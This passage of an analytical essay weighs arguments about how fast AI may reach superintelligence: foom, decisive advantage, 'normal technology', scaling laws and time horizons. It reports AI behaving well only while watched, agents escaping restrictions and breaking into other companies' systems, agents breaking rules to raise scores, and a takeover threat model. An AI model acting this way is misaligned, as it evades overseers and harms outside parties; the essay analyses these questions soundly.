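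Rivals normally catch up with a leader by copying it, hiring away its staff or spying on it. Bostrom thought an AI would be harder to copy from than a company, because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to recruit. A leader far enough ahead might also use methods that its rivals' systems could not adopt.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and in late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". In Yudkowsky's summary of the opposing view, which Hanson had not confirmed, progress in computing comes from many small improvements made across the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of it. An inventor usually gains more by selling an improvement to thousands of others than by keeping it, and projects that fall behind can buy or copy what the leaders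 have found. On this view, AI would speed up economic growth until world output doubled in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single project would get far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky accepted that sharing can keep competitors close together. His example was China, whose economy grew faster than Australia's because it could import existing knowledge. But hominids kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, which could not copy hominid genes. He expected AI projects to resemble the hominids, since their designs differed too much for them to exchange improvements easily and the leaders might keep their methods secret. Above all, he thought the returns on self-improvement could be so high that rivals would have no time to copy anything. In the most extreme case, which he did not consider plausible, a trick that produced superintelligence in five seconds would leave a competitor only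 five seconds to find it too.

He also conceded that programmers had improved chess programs faster once they shared the code openly, and said that this and Hanson's argument had moved him "significantly" towards taking a widely shared takeoff seriously. The present state of the industry is a further reason to do so. *AI #195*, a November newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Secrecy has evidently not kept either company well ahead of the other so far. But both still rely on human researchers to some extent, and in Bostrom's example the rivals are also fairly close until the leader reaches the crossover. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest for the period before AI does most of the work of improving AI.

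### Smooth curves and sudden consequences

The case for a sharp break is compatible with steady gains in benchmark scores. Yudkowsky distinguishes between a system's underlying technology, its mental ability, and its effect on the world. Steady progress in one need not produce steady progress in the next. He argues that AlphaGo contained little new technology yet broke the earlier trend in computer Go.

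Judging intelligence by human standards can also hide rapid progress. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky argues that people place a "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale, although the two are nearly indistinguishable among all possible minds. Suppose a scale puts a chimpanzee at 80, the least able adult at 98 and Einstein at 100, and AI starts at 0 and gains 4 points a year. AI takes 20 years to reach the chimpanzee and another four and a half to reach the least able adult. It then passes the entire human range in six months, which would look like a sudden leap to an observer who had dismissed everything below human level as stupid.

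That picture fits a machine whose abilities all rise together. Current models pass human level on different tasks at different times, which spreads the surprise over years. But Yudkowsky's distinction between ability and effect does not depend on the scale, and a model could still acquire one decisive ability late.

He expects that after any sharp break, people will be able to find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. Fermi's pile, for example, was already close to self-sustaining an hour before it became so. Smooth benchmark curves are therefore weak evidence against his view, but for the same reason they can't support it.

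World output offers a better test. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected it to keep growing along its usual trend until AI abruptly ended that trend. He was willing to argue, contrary to Christiano's prediction, that output would not double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Several years of growth at 15 or 20 per cent would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Ordinary growth is weak evidence either way while AI remains well below the level at which he expects the break.

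### Why there may be only one chance

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and manufacturers change the design. Bostrom thinks people could not do this with superintelligence and would have to get the first one right, because a superintelligence with harmful goals would prevent them from replacing it or changing its goals. Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion, partly because people cannot reliably predict the limits of something more intelligent than they are.

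Experience with weaker systems may not solve the problem. Yudkowsky describes an AI that only partly understands its situation but has noticed that its operators object to certain actions. It avoids those actions, and the operators conclude that it is well behaved. A later version may avoid them only until it can act without anyone noticing. Tests run while the AI expects to be stopped would then not measure how it behaves when nobody can stop it, which is what safety depends on.

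This argument does not require a fast takeoff. Even if going from human level to superintelligence takes ten years, there will be a first system that people can no longer control. A slower takeoff only gives researchers more time to learn from weaker systems beforehand.

The claim depends more heavily on one system gaining a decisive lead. If many AI systems of similar strength exist, one with harmful goals cannot simply take over, and others might help contain it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that in a widely shared takeoff, people would benefit even if only some of the systems cared about them. With a single dominant system, they would get everything or nothing, depending on whether that system cared about them.

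### The events of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought these concerns to a wide audience in the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose subtitle states that superhuman AI "would kill us all". A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed events since its publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. As the title indicates, they think the year brought the outcome the book predicts closer.

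They begin with the AI agents of 2025, which could automate software tasks lasting hours and convinced many ordinary programmers that AI mattered. By March 2026, they write, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos. In April it announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. They then describe agents inside OpenAI that began escaping their restrictions in May, soon reached the internet, and in July broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

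Part of their account comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described the groups of agents as a succession of secret AI "civilizations". Marcus (2026) objected to that description in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, which also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies must test and isolate them far better, but he objects to Patel's language. The dispute matters because agents that "investigate their own mortality", as Yudkowsky and his co-authors put it, sound much more like the scheming AI of their theory than agents that break rules to get a better score.

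The break-ins support the claim that developers can lose control of systems they do not fully understand. If Anthropic did not set out to build a model so good at hacking, Mythos also supports the claim that important abilities can arrive unexpectedly. These events give less support to the idea of a single sharp break. Useful programming agents came first, the dangerous incidents followed over several months at more than one company, and people had time to investigate and respond. No system improved itself without limit or left its competitors far behind. So far, the sequence looks more like the one Christiano expected, in which weaker systems cause serious disruption before the most powerful ones arrive.

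Christiano expects a gradual takeoff but does not find that reassuring. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Christiano had warned on Patel's podcast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue. The warning is consistent with his view because, as *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out, even his gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

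## The case for slow change over decades

Even the gradual takeoff that Christiano expects would take only a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses "normal" to mean that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The term allows for large effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

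### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often treat as one when they discuss AI progress. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn those methods into applications, such as a coding assistant. People and organisations then adopt the applications and change how they work. Each process has its own speed, and AI affects society only when people use it.

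Suppose inventing a method takes two years, turning it into a reliable product takes three, and reorganising an industry around the product takes twenty. If AI cut invention from two years to one month, the whole sequence would still take about 23 years, down from 25.

The electrification of factories shows why reorganisation takes so long. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan describes factories in which one large steam engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the steam engine with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. The gains came when they sent power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and governments had to pass new labour laws, so the whole process took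 40 years.

Narayanan now splits adoption into early adoption, in which individuals learn to use a tool, and adaptation, in which organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of it. He expects adaptation to AI to take decades and thinks it has not really begun, even in software engineering.

### Where mistakes are costly

Adoption is slowest in work where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to understand and may fail in untested conditions. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

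The same caution slows development. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but their development has taken more than two decades because developers could only gradually introduce them to real roads.

The best-known reply to the essay is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group, which forecasts a rapid takeoff, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, and that future AI may need less.

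An AI that learns faster would still have to prove that it is safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that its self-driving cars are no worse, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars that each cover 100,000 miles a year would take three years. Ten thousand cars would take less than four months, but a regulator would first have to allow ten thousand unproven cars on public roads.

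### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. Intelligence has no agreed definition that covers different species, and no single scale can measure it. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment. People owe much of their power to tools, and AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more powerful too.

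Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to leave people behind, mainly because people's tools are improving too. The DeepMind definition of ASI conflicts with this view because it holds human tools at their 2010 level. A system could therefore meet the definition while people who used similar systems kept up with it.

The AI Futures Project replies that an idea can be useful even if it is vague at the margins. Nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that difference would be bad at predicting what either would do. This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it does less to show how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring.

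Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Testing these predictions could help settle the matter. They argue that skilled people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on both tasks. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at human level, since "superforecasters" surpassed earlier experts and better methods then improved on the superforecasters' results.

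In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit can move as data and training improve. They claim that having the most computing power gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess. The prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests, so an AI that merely won more debates than trained debaters would not refute it.

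### A series at a slower pace

This view also implies a series of changes, because industries adapt at different times and AI will keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully prepare for an industrial economy but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. Further transformations may follow the one they describe. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for the gap between transformations, but the AI Futures Project infers from the comparison that they might expect 50 to 100 years. If the gaps were close to that long, schools, courts and labour markets could adjust to one change before the next.

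Genewein and colleagues describe "normal technology" as an alternative in which AI has effects on the scale of the internet, but Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity. They differ mainly over what sets the pace of change. Genewein and colleagues focus on capability and cost, and leave legal and regulatory constraints outside the scope of their paper. Narayanan and Kapoor think these constraints, along with habits and organisations, largely determine how fast society changes.

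In the DeepMind example of cognitive industrialization, a small business can afford a billion-dollar workload after about seven years. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the slow part, reorganising the business to use it, would begin only then. If a large company needs twenty years to reorganise and a small business needs five, the small business may finish first, even though it gets access years later.

Some critics accept the slow pace but object to calling AI "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades to something very much like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do. If so, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they need not resemble those of earlier technologies. Slow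 change could still lead to a world as unfamiliar as fast change would. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny this, since they decline to predict what comes after the period they describe.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor place their own expectations for jobs towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. The economist Daron Acemoglu is near the cautious end. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He used a simple formula:

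productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI in about 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggested that AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of a task, so AI would save about 14.4 per cent of the cost of each task. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53 per cent because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks and AI will probably save less on hard ones.

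Other economists have disputed the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), put figures from other studies into the same formula. Their median gain was about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent is especially open to question because it comes from a study of computer vision and depends on what automation costs. But even if companies automated every task in his exposed 20 per cent, the gain would be only about 2.9 per cent over the decade. A much larger gain would require AI to take on more kinds of work or save far more on each task.

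The formula also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, not new products or scientific discoveries, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years. Genewein and colleagues expect society to change repeatedly through such discoveries, so his estimate is little help in judging their prediction beyond the first decade.

### Fast users and fast laboratories

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users will set the speed of adoption, even if hospitals are cautious, and that AI has already bypassed the institutions that were supposed to slow it down. People can consult a chatbot much as they would an assistant, so they need no special installation and often don't wait for their employer's permission. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

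Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from using it seriously. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor also report that, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose the right model automatically, and by early September they reported that use of the reasoning models had risen dramatically. The example therefore counts partly against them, because it shows that better products can remove some obstacles to adoption very quickly, though changing a menu is far easier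 than changing how a hospital works.

A more serious objection is that AI laboratories need not wait for anyone else, because they are skilled users, face little regulation, and can put a new model to work at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write entire files. The AI Futures Project expects such use to lead to an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories, with very rapid growth but no sudden jump. The resulting superintelligence could then help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

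Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside AI, so a better model does not remove them. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm done by the delay, because it is difficult to get many organisations to act together. The example shows that knowing the solution is often not enough. It does not show how well a far more capable system would persuade or bargain with those organisations, which brings us back to the dispute over intelligence and power.

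Narayanan and Kapoor have become more guarded about AI that improves AI. In 2025 they wrote that their argument holds even if AI improves its own capabilities, but they conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it does. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

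### How they read the gains of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard rapid technical gains as evidence against their view, because they never based it on slow technical progress. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025.

Their main evidence from 2026 comes from software engineering. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. If AI wrote the code instantly and the other two parts took as long as before, an engineer could produce only one and a half times as much. He finds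 that those two parts have grown to fill the time saved.

Mounk objected that AI might learn to do those parts within three to ten years, and that new companies could organise around AI from the start. The growth in jobs refutes the simple prediction that engineers become unnecessary once AI can write code, but it cannot show that later systems will fail at the rest of the work. Tests of whole jobs would provide better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their public evaluations of AI agents into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

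### Resilience

Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but considers AI "abnormal" in its dangers. They read Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) as justifying extraordinary measures, such as laws that stop companies from releasing dangerous models.

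Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such laws would work for long. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's hacking ability is less novel than many others believe. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

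Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Governments would help hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair weaknesses in their software, and would screen orders for synthetic biological material. These defences work against many kinds of attack, so governments need not predict when a particular AI system will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down some of the largest sites on the internet.

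Narayanan and Kapoor are also confident that people can control advanced AI even if its goals are imperfect, and wrote in the 2025 guide that this does not seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI remains close to human level, but expects it to fail against much more capable systems. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 count against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence, since a leading laboratory failed to contain systems that were still far from ASI. However, stricter isolation, an ordinary precaution of the kind they recommend, might have prevented the break-ins.

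Resilience also requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies and local bodies, whereas a president can restrict AI companies with a single order. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States government has been bad at this. If dangerous abilities spread within months, the slow institutions that delay AI's benefits will also delay defences against its misuse.

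## Does more computing power bring steady gains or jumps?

Genewein and colleagues point out that, of the four pathways from AGI to ASI, only scaling has a record that forecasters can extrapolate. For years, developers have trained larger models on more data with more computing power, and the models have improved. If new abilities arrive smoothly, people can anticipate each one, but if they arrive in jumps, a laboratory may finish training a model and find that it can do something nobody has prepared for.

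### What scaling laws predict

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts. The loss on a word is 1 bit if the model gave the correct word a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it gave it one quarter. Developers average the loss over a very large number of words.

Scaling laws describe how the average loss falls as developers add computing power, data and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For computing power, the simplest version is:

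loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computing power, and researchers find a and b by experiment. This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and a thousand times as much cuts it by 29 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The curve has no jumps, and no point on it marks human-level ability.

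Developers get the best results when they increase parameters and training text together. DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed larger models trained on too little text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer with four times as much computing power can double both.

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. Suppose a page of 500 words ends with the answer to a multiplication. A model that learns to multiply improves its prediction of only one of those words, so it could go from always wrong to always right on multiplication while its average loss hardly changes.

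More computing power also helps with some problems far more than with others. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that checks every continuation needs about 35 times as much computing power to look one move further ahead. A thousandfold increase lets it look fewer than two moves further. Genewein and colleagues point out that chess programs became strong by searching more efficiently, for example by learning which continuations to ignore. They expect the link between computing power and intelligence to be similarly indirect in other areas.

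### Sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On the tasks they studied, models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples.

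A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and earns a mark only if every step is correct. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A gain of nine percentage points per step therefore looks like a leap when only the finished task is marked.

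The table extends the example to tasks of different lengths, with an error rate that halves in each generation of models.

| Errors per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 1.25% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 0.63% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 0.31% | 98% | 86% | 21% |
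| 0.16% | 99% | 92% | 46% |

The success rate on the 50-step task rises from near zero to above 50% in three generations. Over the same period, the rate on the 500-step task barely changes, although the models are steadily getting closer to completing it. Models therefore become able to do tasks roughly in order of length, which is one reason to expect separate transformations even if the underlying progress is steady.

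*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to AI agents that buy goods for a company. A purchase takes six steps: finding a supplier, comparing prices, asking about changes to the product, negotiating, paying and checking the delivery. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the purchase succeeds only 53 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never retries. If an agent could catch half of its errors and retry those steps once, its success rate on the 50-step task would rise from 0.5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Learning to notice mistakes could therefore produce a separate jump in performance.

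Schaeffer and his co-authors explain how a jump can arise, but the jump may still matter a great deal to users. An engineer cannot build a bridge from 49 correct calculations and one wrong one, so the all-or-nothing score is the right measure for her. But if she checks the work herself and can fix a wrong calculation in ten minutes, partly correct work is already useful, and the benefit grows gradually. The same model could therefore bring gradual gains to people who supervise it and a sudden change to those who want to let it work unsupervised.

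The argument matters more for forecasting. Anyone who had tracked single-step accuracy could have predicted the jump on the 50-step task, if they knew it took 50 steps. For most real work, such as running a clinical trial, nobody knows how many steps there are or how often a model would fail at each.

### Jumps that remain

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors also acknowledged that some jumps could be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, rather than marking answers right or wrong. Performance still began to improve only once the model's loss fell below a certain level. Scaling laws can help predict when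 a model will reach a given loss, but researchers located these thresholds by studying models that had already crossed them.

Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers they started from. On tasks such as adding longer numbers than those in the training data, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that could not. A continuous score showed the same two groups. Larger models were more likely to succeed, so the average over many training runs can rise smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. If a laboratory can afford only one run of its largest model, whether that model has the ability depends partly on chance.

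*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar jumps within a single training run. The researchers followed ten runs at each of five model sizes. The loss fell smoothly throughout, but abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to use for a task. Even the largest model had only 410 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

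Evidence from larger collections of models suggests that gains are gradual. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, describes a re-analysis of several thousand models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve widely used tests. This result is compatible with jumps in individual abilities, because a typical test contains hundreds of questions that need different abilities. If models acquire those abilities at different scales, the total score rises gradually.

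### Steady averages

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has an even broader measure, the Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than three dozen tests and accounts for the difficulty of each. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In a later analysis that starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

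The 2024 jump on the index came when OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released that December, scored 12.7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from six months earlier. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, those six months would have added about 4 points. By the measure introduced at the start, the extra gain of nearly 9 points is a discontinuity of about one year. After o1, through Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each new record-holder beat the previous one by at most 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate.

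The earlier record is less even. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points. GPT-4 may have been a large jump, since it scores 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the index can't show how far GPT-4 was above the earlier trend.

There is also a dispute about whether progress has changed pace again since late 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 on progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays its estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. He accepts that the public models alone could also be explained by a single step up with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged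 pace. But he thinks only a faster pace fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Whatever its pace, an average this wide can rise smoothly while models leap ahead on single tests.

### Abrupt single tests

Models have made such a leap on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a model learns to solve puzzles in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July the foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2 per cent. In September, less than six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calling the result "a meaningful step change" in the performance of leading models.

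On the Capabilities Index, by contrast, Opus 5 scores 6.6 points above Opus 4.6, which came out five and a half months earlier. That is almost exactly the gain expected at the usual pace of 14 points a year. One of the models' abilities thus went from practically absent to substantial while their overall capability improved at its usual pace.

Jumps like this don't have to come from scaling. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with special software that OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model. Neither the model nor the computing power spent on training it had changed. The foundation cautions that the benchmark's closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of real life, so even a perfect score doesn't establish general intelligence.

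Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found another abrupt change in GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent, while its accuracy rose only modestly. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on questions it fails to answer correctly. Astra's much greater tendency to decline such questions could matter greatly to a doctor or a lawyer.

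Scores on other tests have risen in smaller steps. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported gains of 5 to 9 points over GPT-6 Astra on several tests of professional and scientific work. OpenAI chose which results to report, but they suggest that a new model does not usually bring a leap like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

### Time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the recorded or estimated time a skilled person needs. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the step-by-step example, a model with a 1 per cent error rate per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task. If its error rate halves, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. A smooth fall in errors is therefore enough to produce exponential growth in time horizons.

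METR has struggled to find tasks long enough for the newest models. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Soon afterwards, a METR progress report described even the larger set as nearly saturated. When a model completes almost every task in a set, the results can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. The estimates were already rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a range from 2.7 to 10.4.

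On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that the leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon, the length of task they can complete, doubles every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January results, had found the same pace, about tenfold a year, but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The new figures show no slowdown so far, though METR is cautious about them. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

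The steady curve mainly describes tasks with checkable results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

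In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks such tests give a misleading picture of the future. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real tasks are messier and models can complete only much shorter ones. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, and four months is a short time. Still, his evidence shows that rapid gains on well-defined tasks may not carry over to ordinary work at the same speed.

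Low scores on difficult work are also hard to interpret. Models might be far from able to design a useful test of AI, or they might resemble the models in the middle of the table above, which almost always failed at 500 steps even though their error rate was falling fast. METR would need a measure of partial success to distinguish the two cases.

### The data wall

Steady scaling also requires more and more data. According to Genewein and colleagues, the largest training runs have used about four times as much computing power each year. At that pace, a developer who increases data and parameters at the same rate needs twice as much text each year. If the developer already uses a tenth of all suitable text, it will run out in a little over three years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Images, audio and video would extend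 the supply, but people don't produce these fast enough either.

One remedy is to train models on text that other models have written. If developers repeatedly train a model on its own unaltered output, it stops improving and may get worse. They have had more success when they select or improve the output first. AlphaZero worked in a similar way. It searched for better moves than its first guess, then trained itself to guess those moves. However, the rules of a game determine who has won, and there is no equally reliable way to check whether an essay on business strategy is right. Ding and Wang therefore argue that developers are running out of independent evidence that a text is true, rather than text itself.

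Developers can also create data in simulations. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Genewein and colleagues regard as a very successful example, learned general skills from a very large number of automatically generated tasks in virtual worlds. More computing power lets developers generate more of this data. The method works only where a good simulator exists, which rules out much of biology and economics for now.

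Reinforcement learning has the strongest evidence, because its wider use coincided with the faster progress since 2024. It supplies data through practice. For example, a model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass the tests. Newsroom America notes that developers find it harder to use when success is hard to define exactly or results are slow to appear, as in deciding what to research next. Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. If a laboratory devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to reinforcement learning and triples that share every year, the share reaches 45 per cent after two years and cannot triple again. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the laboratory's total computing power.

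It is also unclear how well current systems learn from experience after training. Epoch AI built a test to see whether AI improves at a complex board game by playing it, and the results suggest that it struggles to do so (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Genewein and colleagues think that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it, because more computing power can produce more data through all of these methods. But the methods work best in mathematics, programming and games. If developers rely on them, AI could become far more capable in those fields while its judgement improves slowly, and average scores would become a poorer guide to how well it can do a particular job.

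### Past human level

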